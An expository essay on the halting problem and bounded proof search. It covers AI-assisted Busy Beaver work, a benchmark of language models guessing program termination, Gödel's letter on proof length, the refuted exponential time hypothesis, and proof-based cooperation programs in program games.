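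In *At the Limits of Computability* (October 2026), Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the University of Cambridge describe a system that finds such rules automatically. They ran it on 1,094 undecided six-state machines. The system runs a machine for five million steps and looks for recurring patterns on the tape. The language model Gemini 3.1 Pro then writes a short program to predict how the lengths of the blocks change from one appearance of a pattern to the next. If the program predicts every recorded change correctly, the model drafts a proof, and an agent formalizes it in Lean.

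Data from the run alone can be misleading. In the paper's worked example, the first attempt at rules for Antihydra has no rule for halting, because the machine never reached that point in the observed run. As a result, the rules give a block of length −1 when a is 0 and b is odd. The model can find the missing rule by starting the machine from tapes it chooses, including ones the machine might never produce by itself. Lean then checks each rule against the machine's table and checks that the rules cover every case they can lead to.

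The system proved rules for 11 machines that nobody had analysed in this way. Four came from the original pipeline and seven from a follow-up search with a newer model. For one of the 11, the rules again describe a pair (a, b), which starts at (0, 9) and continues through (4, 6), (7, 12), (7, 30) and (1, 75). The machine halts if and only if it reaches a pair in which a is at least 1 and b is 2a − 1, 2a + 1, 2a + 12 or 2a + 14. Dos Santos and colleagues did not determine whether this machine or any of the other ten halts. They provisionally call all 11 Cryptids. The Busy Beaver community uses a narrower definition, which also requires the underlying problem to be hard, and some of the 11 may turn out to be easy now that their rules are known.

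The number of undecided machines on the bbchallenge wiki fell from 1,094 on June 29, 2026 to 608 on October 30. According to the wiki's bulletin, BusyBeaverWiki, AI solvers were a large factor in September's progress. Blanchard and colleagues still predict that nobody will ever prove the value of S(6), deliberately echoing Brady's prediction about S(5). Their reason is stronger than Brady's, because finding S(6) requires deciding whether Antihydra halts.

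### Language models as guessers

A language model can also give a verdict on a program without proving anything. In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (2026), Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues tested five models on 2,328 C programs from the 2025 International Competition on Software Verification. About two thirds of the programs halt on every input. The models had to answer "terminating", "non-terminating" or "unknown". A model that answered "non-terminating" also had to supply a witness, a graph of program states containing a cycle that the program can follow forever. A separate tool, UAutomizer, checked the witnesses.

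The competition's scoring punishes bad guesses:

| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Correct "terminating" | +2 |
| Correct "non-terminating" with a valid witness | +1 |
| Correct "non-terminating" with an invalid witness | 0 |
| "Unknown" | 0 |
| Wrong "non-terminating" | −16 |
| Wrong "terminating" | −32 |

Under these rules, "terminating" is a better answer than "unknown" only if the model's confidence is above 94%. Four of the five models rarely answered "unknown" (GPT-5 did so 0.5% of the time and Qwen3-32B 2%), but GPT-4o did so 26% of the time. Sultan and colleagues also scored the models by consensus, taking ten answers to each program and counting the result as "unknown" if the definite answers disagreed. For Qwen3-32B, this raised the share of unknowns to 23% and the total score from 225 to 2,895. GPT-4o's score rose from −5,145 to 546.

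With consensus scoring, GPT-5 reached 3,520 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 3,448, which would have placed them second and third in the competition, behind the specialised tool PROTON. PROTON's answers are also partly guesses. It can prove that a program runs forever, but when it can't, it may fall back on checks that indicate the program very likely terminates without proving it.

The comparison is limited because the models weren't official entrants and used far more computing power than the competition allows. The programs are also public, so the models may have seen them in training. Sultan and colleagues doubt that this explains the results, partly because renaming functions and variables made no difference. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't show what current models can do.

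The models were much worse at supporting their answers. When GPT-5 correctly answered "non-terminating", its witness was valid only 41% of the time. The format may be part of the problem, since on 40 short programs Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a valid graph on the first try 80% of the time, but correctly stated which inputs make the program run forever 87% of the time. Program length probably matters more, since most graphs for these short programs were valid, and all the models' scores fell as programs got longer.

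A checker can turn a guesser into a partial decider that reports "non-terminating" only when the checker accepts the guesser's witness, and otherwise answers "unknown". If the checker is sound, a bad guess leads to "unknown" rather than a wrong answer. GPT-5 would have settled about 41% of the non-terminating programs this way. Its "terminating" answers would need a different kind of proof, because the test accepted them without any. The DeepMind system already combines a guesser and a checker, using a language model to supply guesses and Lean to check them.

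### Deciding almost all programs

In *The Halting Problem Is Decidable on a Set of Asymptotic Probability One*, Joel David Hamkins and Alexei Miasnikov (2006) proved that for one kind of Turing machine, a single decider can answer "unknown" for a share of the n-state machines that approaches zero as n grows. In their model, the tape has a left end and continues forever to the right. The head starts on the leftmost cell, and the machine stops if the head moves off the left end.

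If a machine's table is chosen at random, there is a one-half chance that the machine moves left at once and falls off the end of the tape. Otherwise, each move is like a coin flip as long as the machine keeps entering new states. A head that moves left or right at random will eventually reach the end of the tape. A machine with n states makes on the order of √n moves before it repeats a state, so machines with more states are more likely to fall off before repeating one.

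The decider runs the machine until it stops or enters a state for the second time. It answers "halts" in the first case and "unknown" in the second. By a rough calculation, it settles about 97% of machines with a million states, but that is because nearly all of these machines crash before they do anything interesting.

This proof doesn't work for a tape that is infinite in both directions, as in the Busy Beaver problem, because such a tape has no end for the machine to fall off. In some programming languages, the result is false. Suppose that every text counts as a program, that nonsense texts halt, and that the computer ignores everything after a marker such as `END` (Perl has a similar one). For any program q, a fixed share of all sufficiently long texts begin with q and the marker, and they all behave like q. A partial decider that settled almost all texts would have to settle at least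 one of these. We could therefore find out whether q halts by trying longer and longer endings after the marker until the decider gave a definite answer. This would decide halting for every q, which is impossible, so no such partial decider exists.

Neither result reveals much about the programs people write, since nobody chooses those at random. In a program game, the opponent's author may have picked a hard case on purpose.

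### Probabilities in place of "unknown"

A predictor can also replace "unknown" with a probability. *Logical Induction* (Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them every day as a search finds new proofs. It treats the probabilities as prices for bets on the statements, and sets them so that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If a program q halts, the probability of "q halts" tends to 1. If S proves that q runs forever, the probability tends to 0, and if q runs forever but S can't prove it, the probability settles strictly between 0 and 1. The method can also learn from patterns. If an efficient procedure lists infinitely many programs that all halt, the probability assigned on day n to the nth program halting tends to 1, even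 if the programs take far too long to run. This is consistent with Turing's theorem because the probability for a particular program may be badly wrong for a long time, and the theorems about these limits don't give a date by which it will be close to its final value.

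## Limits on running time and on proof length

A question about what a program will ever do often becomes decidable when the question includes a limit on running time or proof length. No algorithm can decide for every program p whether p halts, but simple algorithms can decide whether p halts within t steps and whether S has a proof of φ with at most k symbols. These algorithms can be extremely slow, and their answers don't always settle the question without the limit.

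### Halting within t steps

We can answer the bounded halting question by running the program and counting:

```
def halts_within(t, p, x):
    run p on x for at most t steps
    return True if p halted, otherwise False
```

This program always stops and is always right. It can take a long time because it has to run p for all t steps unless p halts sooner, and counting and simulating the steps adds some overhead. Ryan Williams's lecture slides from MIT describe a machine with several tapes that simulates t steps of any machine M in time proportional to t multiplied by the length of M's description. If t is written in decimal, adding a zero to it makes the input only one symbol longer but can make the program take up to ten times as long.

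For many programs there is a faster way. If a program counts to a million and stops, we can see from its text roughly how long it will take. But no method that is right about every program can be much faster than t steps in every case. The proof is the argument about D_h with a clock added. Let c be any predictor that always answers correctly whether p halts on x within t steps, and choose a value for t:

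```
def E_t(p):
    if c(t, p, p):
        while true: continue
    else:
        return
```

Let e be the text of E_t, and run E_t on e. If c returned True, E_t would loop forever and c would be wrong. So c returns False, and E_t halts. But False is correct only if E_t halts after step t. Since E_t does almost nothing before halting except run c, c must use nearly all of the t steps.

`halts_within` passes this test because it is slow. E_t is still running its first line when it reaches the limit, as D_h was with the 1,000-step decider, so `halts_within` correctly returns False.

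The same argument proves the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in the 1960s. Roughly, programs with enough extra time can solve problems that programs with less time can't. University of Waterloo's *Time Complexity* works through one case. The input is a program's text followed by some zeros, with n symbols in total, and the question is whether the program accepts this input within n² steps. A simulator can answer in time proportional to n³. If a program T could answer in time proportional to n, then a program that runs T and reverses its answer would also take time proportional to n. When the reversing program runs on its own text followed by enough zeros, it finishes in less than n² steps, so T's answer about it is wrong.

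As with halting, each fast predictor fails on a program built from it, though a slower predictor may get the same program right. In a program game, this favours the side with more running time. A program that can run its opponent's predictor to the end and still have a few steps left can do the opposite of the prediction.

### Searching every proof up to a limit

The program that looks for proofs is nearly as short. This is a simplified version of the one in Critch and colleagues, which goes through all possible texts in alphabetical order:

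```
def proof_search(k, phi):
    for text in all_texts_up_to(k):
        if proof_checker(text, phi):
            return True
    return False
```

`proof_checker` returns True if the text is a valid proof of φ in S, and False otherwise. There are finitely many texts of at most k symbols, and each check halts, so the search halts.

The program decides □_k φ, the statement that φ has a proof of at most k symbols. Since S is sound, an output of True implies that φ is true, but an output of False implies only that φ has no proof within that limit.

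To look for a definite no, we have to search for a proof of the opposite statement:

```
def settle(k, phi):
    if proof_search(k, phi): return "yes"
    if proof_search(k, "not " + phi): return "no"
    return "unknown"
```

This is a partial decider for φ. Raising k can turn an "unknown" into a yes or a no, but never changes an existing yes or no.

The search takes a very long time. With an alphabet of 100 symbols, there are 100^10, or 10^20, texts of ten symbols, and including shorter texts adds about 1%. A computer that checked a billion texts a second would need around 3,200 years. Each additional symbol multiplies the time by 100. If DUPOC(10) used this search against CooperateBot, whose program is just `return C`, it would run for about 3,200 years and then defect because it had found no proof that CooperateBot cooperates.

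Checking a single proof takes far less time than searching for one. A crude checker that compared every symbol in a million-symbol proof with every other symbol would make 10^12 comparisons, which would take about 17 minutes at a billion per second. An exhaustive search might have to check every text of that length, and the number of such texts has about two million digits.

In practice, people don't search for proofs in alphabetical order. Critch and colleagues use that order for simplicity, and expect their results to hold for verifiers that search more efficiently. But can any search method always avoid exponential running time?

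### Gödel's letter to von Neumann

In a letter to John von Neumann dated March 20, 1956, the logician Kurt Gödel considered a machine that takes a formula F of first-order logic and a number n and determines whether F has a proof of n symbols. (First-order logic supplies the general rules of reasoning, to which Peano Arithmetic adds axioms about numbers.) He asked how fast the best possible machine's running time must grow with n on the formula that is hardest for it. The letter came to light only in 1988, and *Kurt Gödel (1906-1978)* (2006), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, reprints an English translation.

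Gödel wrote that if the time a machine needs to determine whether a formula has a proof of length n grew only in proportion to n, or even n², the consequences would be of "the greatest importance". A machine could then do all of a mathematician's work on yes-or-no questions, apart from choosing the axioms. Turing had shown that no machine can determine whether an arbitrary formula has a proof, whatever its length. But mathematicians could choose an n so large that a longer proof would not interest them, and drop the problem if the machine found nothing.

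Gödel thought such a machine was quite possible. He could prove only that the time must grow at least in proportion to n, and he knew of other problems that can be solved without trying every case. He wondered whether testing if a number is prime was another. It was, and in 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found a method that always finishes in time bounded by a fixed power of the number of digits.

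Gödel's letter doesn't include a proof of his lower bound. Buss supplied one in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs II* (1995) and outlines it in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs* (2021). It is another diagonal argument with a time limit. Suppose a machine M always decides correctly, in fewer than δn steps, whether a formula has a proof of at most n symbols, where δ is a small fixed fraction. Let F be a formula that states, in effect, "M does not accept F within δn steps". If M accepts F, then F is false, although M's answer means that F has a proof. If M rejects F, then F is true, and we can prove it by describing M's run. That proof has at most n symbols, so M should have accepted F.

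The main difficulty is making the description of the run short enough. Buss divides M's tapes into blocks of roughly log n symbols and records the situation only when M moves from one group of blocks to another.

Gödel's question is closely related to P versus NP, the open problem of whether two classes of yes-or-no questions are the same. P contains the questions that some program can answer in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most a fixed power of the input's length. NP contains those where every yes answer has a certificate that a program can check in polynomial time. Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) describes P = NP informally as the idea that whatever we can verify efficiently, we can also compute efficiently.

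If we measure time against the budget k, the problem of deciding whether φ has a proof of at most k symbols is in NP, because the proof is the certificate. Buss proved that the problem is NP-complete even for propositional logic, which has connectives such as "and", "or" and "not" but no quantifiers. A polynomial-time method for an NP-complete problem would give one for every problem in NP, so this problem has a polynomial-time method if and only if P = NP. Urquhart, in *Von Neumann, Gödel and complexity theory*, says that Gödel's letter to von Neumann can be seen as the first formulation of the P versus NP question.

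Even if P = NP, the exponent in the running time might be too high for the algorithm to be useful. If the limit on proof length, k, is a billion symbols, then k² is 10^18 steps, which the fastest supercomputers can do in seconds, but k^10 is 10^90 steps, which no computer will ever finish. In his letter, Gödel asks specifically about k and k².

Buss argues that Gödel's hope was probably mistaken. Mathematics is inherently difficult, even for people and machines working together, and some of that difficulty can be expressed as questions about whether fairly short proofs exist. There is therefore probably no fast and reliable way to answer those questions.

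The success of AI systems at proving theorems does little to weaken the first premise, because it is not much evidence that Gödel's machine can exist. Runge (2026), in *On AI and Progress in Mathematics*, writes that these systems are already better at proving theorems than the best human mathematicians. But when they fail to find a proof, a short one may still exist. Runge describes the reach of such a system as the set of theorems that it can prove with at least a given probability within a given computing budget. Gödel's machine would find out for certain whether there was a proof of length n.

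### The exponential time hypothesis

The exponential time hypothesis, a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP, turned out to be false in October 2026. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed it in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem about n variables that can each be true or false. The input is a list of conditions such as "a is true, or b is false, or c is true", and the question is whether all of them can hold at once. Trying every combination of values takes about 2^n steps. The hypothesis says that the time needed must grow at least as fast as 2^(εn) for some fixed ε above zero.

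OpenAI published an AI-generated refutation of the exponential time hypothesis on October 26, with a Lean-checked proof, and Anthropic published another. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives the running time of the new algorithms as 2^O(n log log n / √log n). The exponent grows more slowly than n, which refutes the hypothesis, but faster than n^c for any c below 1. This is not polynomial time, so P versus NP remains open, as Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* notes.

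Strassle and Subercaseaux (2026), in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, extended the result from 3-SAT to nondeterministic machines, which are imaginary machines that can make guesses and accept an input if at least one sequence of guesses works. An ordinary machine can simulate t steps of such a machine in 2^O(t / √log t) steps, whereas trying every sequence takes about 2^t. Their method cuts the run into short segments and turns each into a condition that a 3-SAT-like solver can handle.

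The improvement is still theoretical. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that no algorithm of this type beats the older methods on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2^6000 variables, while the observable universe contains about 2^266 atoms. Impagliazzo told AFP, in an interview published by The Standard (2026), that almost no one would see immediate consequences, though improvements might follow.

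Brunner and colleagues suggest replacing the refuted hypothesis with an older one that Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. Under the older hypothesis, no algorithm for satisfiability problems reduces the exponent to n raised to a fixed power below 1, such as n^0.99. The new algorithms are consistent with it.

### Proving compared with running

A proof about a program can be much shorter than the program's run. Consider this entry in a program game:

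```
def CountThenCooperate(opponent_text):
    n = 0
    while n < 10**100:
        n = n + 1
    return C
```

At 10^18 steps a second, the count would take at least 10^82 seconds, and the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old. But a few lines are enough to prove that the program cooperates:

1. After 0 passes through the loop, n is 0.
2. If n is m after m passes, and m is less than 10^100, the loop runs again and n is m + 1 after m + 1 passes.
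3. By induction, n is m after m passes, for every m up to 10^100.
4. After 10^100 passes, n is therefore 10^100, so the loop ends and the program returns C.

If we replace 10^100 with 10^1000, the count takes 10^900 times as long, but the proof needs only a few extra characters.

A proof can also show that a loop never stops. If the loop's condition were `n >= 0`, a similar induction would show that n never becomes negative, so the program would never return a move.

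However, the alphabetical search in `proof_search` would take longer to find the proof above than the program would take to count to 10^100. There are already 10^100 texts of 50 symbols, and a formal version of the proof would certainly be longer than 50 symbols. Proving is faster than running only with a better way of finding the proof, such as recognising that a counting loop calls for induction.

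Some programs are easier to run than to prove anything about. For example, a program might scramble its opponent's text with a thousand rounds of arithmetic and cooperate if the result is even. A computer can run it in a fraction of a second. Unless the arithmetic has a useful pattern, a proof of the program's choice would have to follow the calculation step by step, and could easily have many thousands of symbols. A search would have to find that proof among all texts of that length.

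In such a case, the sensible way to get the proof is to run the program and write down what happens. Duclaux and colleagues call simulation and provability two sides of the same coin because a completed simulation is itself a proof of what the program does.

### Why no budget is always enough

For any budget k, we can write a program whose move S can prove, but not in k symbols or fewer:

```
def Opposite_k(opponent_text):
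    if proof_search(k, "Opposite_k returns D"):
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

If the search found a proof that Opposite_k returns D, the program would return C, and S would have proved something false. Since S is sound, the search finds no such proof and the program returns D. So "Opposite_k returns D" is true but has no proof of at most k symbols. It has a longer proof, because the program halts and a proof can list every step of its run.

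An opponent that uses S with budget k therefore can't prove that Opposite_k defects. An opponent with a large enough budget can, but it can't prove that the corresponding program for its own budget defects. Like E_t, Opposite_k carries out the opponent's whole search and then takes a few more steps.

What if we remove the limit and let the search continue until it finds something? Suppose that S is sound and that, for every program q, it proves either that q halts or that q runs forever. Then this program would be a complete decider for halting:

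```
def decide_halting(q):
    for k in 1, 2, 3, ...:
        if proof_search(k, "q halts"): return "halts"
        if proof_search(k, "q runs forever"): return "runs forever"
```

If a sound proof system S could prove, for every program q, either that q halts or that q runs forever, then a program could decide halting by searching through all the proofs in S. It would eventually find one of the two proofs, and the proof would be right because S is sound. But no program can decide halting for every program, so there must be some q for which S proves neither statement. This is a form of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which says that a system like Peano Arithmetic leaves some statements unsettled. Any such q runs forever, because S can prove that a program halts whenever it does.

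We can also write down an example:

```
def Unproved():
    for k in 1, 2, 3, ...:
        if proof_search(k, "Unproved runs forever"): return
```

If S proved that Unproved runs forever, the search would find the proof and the program would halt, so S would have proved a falsehood. Since S is sound, there is no such proof, and the program runs forever. Our proof of this assumes that S is sound, which S can't prove about itself. We could add "Unproved runs forever" to S as an axiom. The new system would still be sound, but it would have its own version of Unproved, which searches for proofs in the new system.

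The blog post *godels lost letter* (2009) quotes a passage in which Turing distinguishes his result from Gödel's. Gödel had found propositions that a particular system can neither prove nor refute, while Turing proved that no machine can determine, for every formula, whether it has a proof. No machine can do this for S either. If q halts, S proves "q halts", and if q doesn't halt, S doesn't prove it, because S is sound. A program that could determine whether "q halts" has a proof of any length would therefore decide halting. `proof_search` can give a definite answer about whether a proof exists only because of its limit k.

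Longer statements may need longer proofs, but no computable function f can guarantee that every provable statement of n symbols has a proof of at most f(n) symbols. If such an f existed, we could find out whether q halts by taking the length n of the statement "q halts", calculating f(n), and running `proof_search` with that budget. If it found a proof, q would halt. If it found nothing, there would be no proof of any length, so q would run forever. This would again be a complete decider for halting, which can't exist.

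For any computable function f, however fast it grows, some provable statement has no proof of f(n) symbols or fewer, where n is the number of symbols in the statement. A sufficient limit does exist for each n, because only finitely many statements have n symbols. If each provable one is matched with its shortest proof, the length of the longest of these proofs is enough for all of them. But no program can calculate that length for every n, just as no program can calculate the Busy Beaver record for every number of states.

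Some natural statements have only very long proofs. An example is "Peano Arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction with at most n symbols", which takes very few symbols to write even when n is 10^100. According to Buss (2021), Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák proved that the length of its shortest proof in Peano Arithmetic grows at least as fast as some fixed power of n. Pudlák later raised this lower bound to n/(log n)² for a suitable version of the axioms. For n = 10^100, the improved bound is about 10^95 symbols, up to a constant factor.

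The proof is much shorter in a stronger system. Second-order arithmetic, which can also reason about sets of numbers, proves that Peano Arithmetic contains no contradictions at all, and the statement about 10^100 symbols follows in a line or two. Gödel announced in 1936 that no computable function limits how much shorter proofs can become when moving to a stronger system. He counted lines rather than symbols and never published a proof, but others later proved the version for symbols.

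A player with a small budget and a strong proof system may be able to prove things about an opponent that a player with a huge budget and a weaker system can't. But the player with the stronger system has to trust more axioms. If one of them is false, the system may prove that an opponent cooperates when it defects.

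## What to do when no proof is found

A search may end without a proof, whatever the budget and the proof system. A partial decider can then answer "unknown", but a player in a program game has to return C or D. Critch and colleagues point out that even putting off the decision counts as an action.

The move that a program makes when its search fails is its default action. DUPOC(k) defects by default:

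```
def DUPOC_k(opponent_text):
    if proof_search(k, "opponent(DUPOC_k) == C"):
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

The sentence in quotation marks states that the opponent returns C when it receives DUPOC_k's text. CUPOD(k), short for "Cooperate Unless Proof Of Defection", has the two letters the other way round:

```
def CUPOD_k(opponent_text):
    if proof_search(k, "opponent(CUPOD_k) == D"):
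        return D
    else:
        return C
```

Each program's move depends on what the opponent does against it and on whether S can prove this in k symbols or fewer:

| Opponent's move | Proof of that move within k symbols? | DUPOC(k) | CUPOD(k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Yes | C | C |
| C | No | D | C |
| D | Yes | D | D |
| D | No | D | C |

When there is a short enough proof of what the opponent will do, both programs make the same move as the opponent. They differ only when there is no such proof, in which case DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. A bank that lends only to people who can document their income follows DUPOC's rule, while a criminal court that acquits unless the prosecution proves guilt follows CUPOD's.

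### One-sided guarantees

No opponent can exploit DUPOC(k) by defecting while DUPOC(k) cooperates. DUPOC(k) cooperates only after it finds a proof that the opponent cooperates with it, and since S is sound, the opponent does cooperate. By the same argument, CUPOD(k) never exploits its opponent, because it defects only after it finds a proof that the opponent defects.

Both results hold for every opponent and every k. The order of the search doesn't matter either, as long as the program accepts only valid proofs.

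With Critch's payoffs, DUPOC's guarantee means that the player who submits it always gets at least 1. CUPOD's guarantee gives the same minimum to the other player, while the player who submits CUPOD may get 0 and can never get more than 2.

The guarantees also require the proof to be about the actual opponent. Duclaux and colleagues study a version of DUPOC that receives only a list of programs the opponent might be, with a probability for each. It cooperates if the programs it can prove cooperative have a high enough total probability. Suppose the threshold is 90%, and the list gives CooperateBot 95% and DefectBot 5%. This version cooperates, and if the opponent is in fact DefectBot, it gets 0 even though its proof about CooperateBot was correct.

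### Budgets of ten and a billion

When CUPOD(10) plays DefectBot, it looks for a proof of `DefectBot(CUPOD_10) == D` with at most ten characters. The sentence is true, but `DefectBot(` alone takes up ten characters, and in the proof system that Duclaux and colleagues use, a proof is at least as long as the sentence it proves. So CUPOD(10) finds no proof and cooperates, and DefectBot exploits it.

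CUPOD(10^9) defects because the proof fits within its budget. The sentence it has to prove is slightly longer because it includes the budget, but a billion has only ten digits.

Duclaux and colleagues use this difference in growth to show that, in the mirror-image case of DUPOC(k) against CooperateBot, every large enough budget lets DUPOC(k) find a proof of cooperation. S can prove once, for all k, that CooperateBot cooperates with DUPOC(k). This general proof has a fixed length, and applying it to a particular k adds little more than the digits of k. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the general proof takes 5,000 symbols and applying it takes another 100 plus one per digit. For a four-digit k, the proof then takes 5,104 symbols, which fits in a budget of 5,200 but not in one of 5,000. Duclaux and colleagues prove that a threshold exists but do not calculate it.

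These are the results against the two simplest opponents, with the proof-searching program's move first and its payoff in brackets:

| | Budget 10 | Budget 10^9 |
|---|---|---|
| DUPOC against CooperateBot | D, C (3) | C, C (2) |
| DUPOC against DefectBot | D, D (1) | D, D (1) |
| CUPOD against CooperateBot | C, C (2) | C, C (2) |
| CUPOD against DefectBot | C, D (0) | D, D (1) |

The results in the middle two rows are the same at every budget because the program is searching for a proof of a false statement, and a sound system has none. In the other two rows, the larger budget helps CUPOD but lowers DUPOC's score by a point. DUPOC(10) exploits CooperateBot because it defects when it can't find a proof that CooperateBot will cooperate, and with the larger budget it finds one.

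### Legible and illegible programs

A program is legible to an opponent if the opponent can prove, within its own budget, what the program will do. CooperateBot is legible to DUPOC(10^9) but not to DUPOC(10).

A legible program can be slow to run. For example, a program that counts to 10^100 before cooperating has a short proof of cooperation. A program that scrambles its opponent's text before choosing may need a very long proof, even though it runs in a fraction of a second. If that program cooperates with DUPOC(k) but the shortest proof of this has more than k symbols, DUPOC(k) defects. Critch and colleagues describe such opponents as made of "spaghetti code" and note that DUPOC doesn't reward them for cooperating.

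A program can also be illegible because it is long. A sentence about an opponent has to identify it, usually through a code number about as long as the program. If somebody adds a comment of a million random symbols to CooperateBot, DUPOC(100,000) probably can't prove anything about it. Critch therefore also considers programs that search for proofs of up to k + G(ℓ) symbols, where ℓ is the length of the opponent's code and G is an increasing function.

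Some programs are designed so that a bounded proof search can't predict them. Opposite_k, for example, searches for a proof that it defects and cooperates if it finds one. It always defects, but S can't prove this in k symbols or fewer, so CUPOD(k) finds no proof and cooperates. Giving CUPOD a larger budget doesn't help, because the budget is part of its source code, where the opponent can read it and use it. Swapping C and D in Opposite_k gives a program that cooperates with DUPOC(k), even though DUPOC(k) always defects against it.

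The two defaults therefore give opposing players different incentives. Against DUPOC(k), a legible cooperator earns 2, any defector earns 1 and an illegible cooperator earns 0, so the best reply is to cooperate in a way that is easy to prove. Against CUPOD(k), an illegible defector earns 3, a cooperator earns 2 and a legible defector earns 1, so the best reply is to defect in a way that CUPOD(k) cannot prove.

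DUPOC can cooperate with a large program that is hard to read in places, as long as the part that chooses the move in this game is simple and the rest can't interfere with it.

It is less clear how much software could meet even this standard. In *49*, an episode of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld likes the proof-based approach but asks which programs anyone can prove things about in practice. Filan suggests treating the proofs as a stand-in for well-founded beliefs about the other side. Oesterheld agrees, but this leaves some gap between the theorems and any real use of them, because DUPOC's guarantee relies on proofs that can't be wrong, and well-founded beliefs can be false.

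### Which default earns more

A simple calculation illustrates how the better default depends on the game. Suppose that an opponent is unreadable, so that we can prove neither that it cooperates nor that it defects, and that it cooperates with probability p whatever we do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the average payoffs are:

- Defecting: 3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p
- Cooperating: 2p + 0(1 − p) = 2p

Defecting earns one point more than cooperating for every p, so it is the better default. This is the usual dominance argument, which applies here because we assumed that the opponent's move doesn't depend on ours.

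In a stag hunt, two hunters each choose between a stag, which they can catch only together, and a hare, which either can catch alone. Hunting the stag counts as cooperating. Suppose a shared stag is worth 4 to each hunter, hunting the stag alone is worth 0, and a hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does. If the other hunter cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 4p on average and defecting earns 3, so cooperation is the better default when p exceeds 3/4.

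The relevant p is the share of cooperators among unreadable opponents, which may be quite different from their share among all opponents. Imagine 100 possible opponents:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Legible | 60 | 20 |
| Unreadable | 10 | 10 |

Of the 100 opponents, 70 cooperate, including only 10 of the 20 unreadable ones. In the stag hunt, DUPOC would earn 3.6 on average, because it shares a stag with the 60 readable cooperators and catches a hare the other 40 times. CUPOD would earn 3.4, because it shares a stag with all 70 cooperators and catches a hare against the 20 readable defectors, but gets nothing against the 10 unreadable defectors. CUPOD would do better than DUPOC only if fewer than 5 of the 20 unreadable opponents defected.

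The assumption that the opponent cooperates with probability p "whatever we do" is a strong one in a game where programs read each other, because the opponent may be able to predict our move even when we can't predict its move. Suppose that it cooperates with probability a if our default is to cooperate, and with probability b if our default is to defect. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating by default then earns 2a on average and defecting by default earns 1 + 2b, so cooperating is better if a exceeds b by more than 1/2. For example, if the opponent always predicts our move and matches it, then a is 1 and b is 0, and cooperating earns 2 instead of 1.

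Neither DUPOC nor CUPOD contains any of these payoffs. Oesterheld points out in Filan's interview that "cooperate" and "defect" are only labels in DUPOC's code, and we could call them A and B. The two programs have the same design with the labels swapped, which determines what happens when they meet.

### DUPOC against CUPOD

When DUPOC(k) plays CUPOD(k), DUPOC looks for a proof that CUPOD cooperates, and CUPOD looks for a proof that DUPOC defects. The guarantees rule out only one outcome, in which DUPOC cooperates and CUPOD defects. Three are left:

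- DUPOC finds its proof and CUPOD doesn't, so both cooperate.
- CUPOD finds its proof and DUPOC doesn't, so both defect.
- Neither finds a proof, so DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates.

In 2022, Critch and colleagues conjectured that the third outcome occurs for large k, but they couldn't prove it. They considered a symmetry argument in which the two programs should play opposite moves, because CUPOD's code is DUPOC's with C and D exchanged, and DUPOC can't be the one that cooperates.

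This argument has a gap because both programs use the same proof checker, and exchanging the letters in the programs doesn't exchange them inside the checker. Suppose the proof system writes C as 0 and D as 1. The axioms of arithmetic treat these numbers differently. For example, 1 comes directly after another whole number and 0 doesn't. The shortest proof that some program returns 0 might therefore be a few symbols shorter than the shortest proof that its mirror image returns 1. If only one of the two proofs fits within k symbols, the programs no longer mirror each other.

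In November 2026, Duclaux and colleagues closed this gap with a proof system that treats the two moves alike. Each move has its own symbol, and the axiom about these symbols doesn't fix which is 0 and which is 1. The system also includes that axiom with the symbols exchanged. Every symbol adds one to the length of a proof.

Exchanging the two symbols throughout any proof in this system gives a valid proof of the exchanged sentence, with the same length. The rules of logic don't depend on which symbol appears, so each step is still valid. The axioms of Peano Arithmetic contain neither symbol, so they stay the same. The axiom about the moves becomes its exchanged version, which is also an axiom. For example, a proof that DefectBot returns D becomes a proof that CooperateBot returns C. So a sentence has a proof of at most k symbols if and only if the exchanged sentence does. Duclaux and colleagues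 call the exchange "transposition".

A further difficulty is that these sentences are about programs. Arithmetic refers to a program by a code number, and exchanging the symbols for C and D doesn't change a number, so a sentence about DUPOC would still be about DUPOC after the exchange, when it ought to be about CUPOD. Duclaux and colleagues solve this by naming programs differently. DUPOC and CUPOD share one template with blanks for the moves, and each program's name consists of the template and the order in which to fill in the two symbols. Exchanging the symbols in DUPOC's name then gives CUPOD's name.

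With these names, two programs and their mirror images run in parallel. Whenever an original program searches for a proof, its mirror image searches with the same budget for that proof with C and D exchanged, and either both searches succeed or both fail. So exchanging C and D in both programs changes both of their moves.

Let x be DUPOC(k)'s move against CUPOD(k). If we swap C and D in both programs, DUPOC(k) becomes CUPOD(k) and CUPOD(k) becomes DUPOC(k). By the theorem, CUPOD(k)'s move against DUPOC(k) is then the opposite of x, so one program cooperates and the other defects. By soundness, DUPOC(k) can't cooperate with a defector, so DUPOC(k) defects and CUPOD(k) cooperates. This holds at every k, including budgets too small to prove anything. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, DUPOC earns 3 and CUPOD earns 0. Duclaux and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, and AI agents wrote most of the Lean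 code.

Both programs therefore fail to find a proof, but the sentences they search for proofs of are true. CUPOD cooperates and DUPOC defects, but S can't prove either fact in k symbols or fewer, even though each program is only a few lines long.

The argument holds only if the budgets are equal. For example, DUPOC with a large enough budget can prove that CUPOD(10) cooperates with it, because ten symbols are too few to prove that DUPOC defects. DUPOC then cooperates too.

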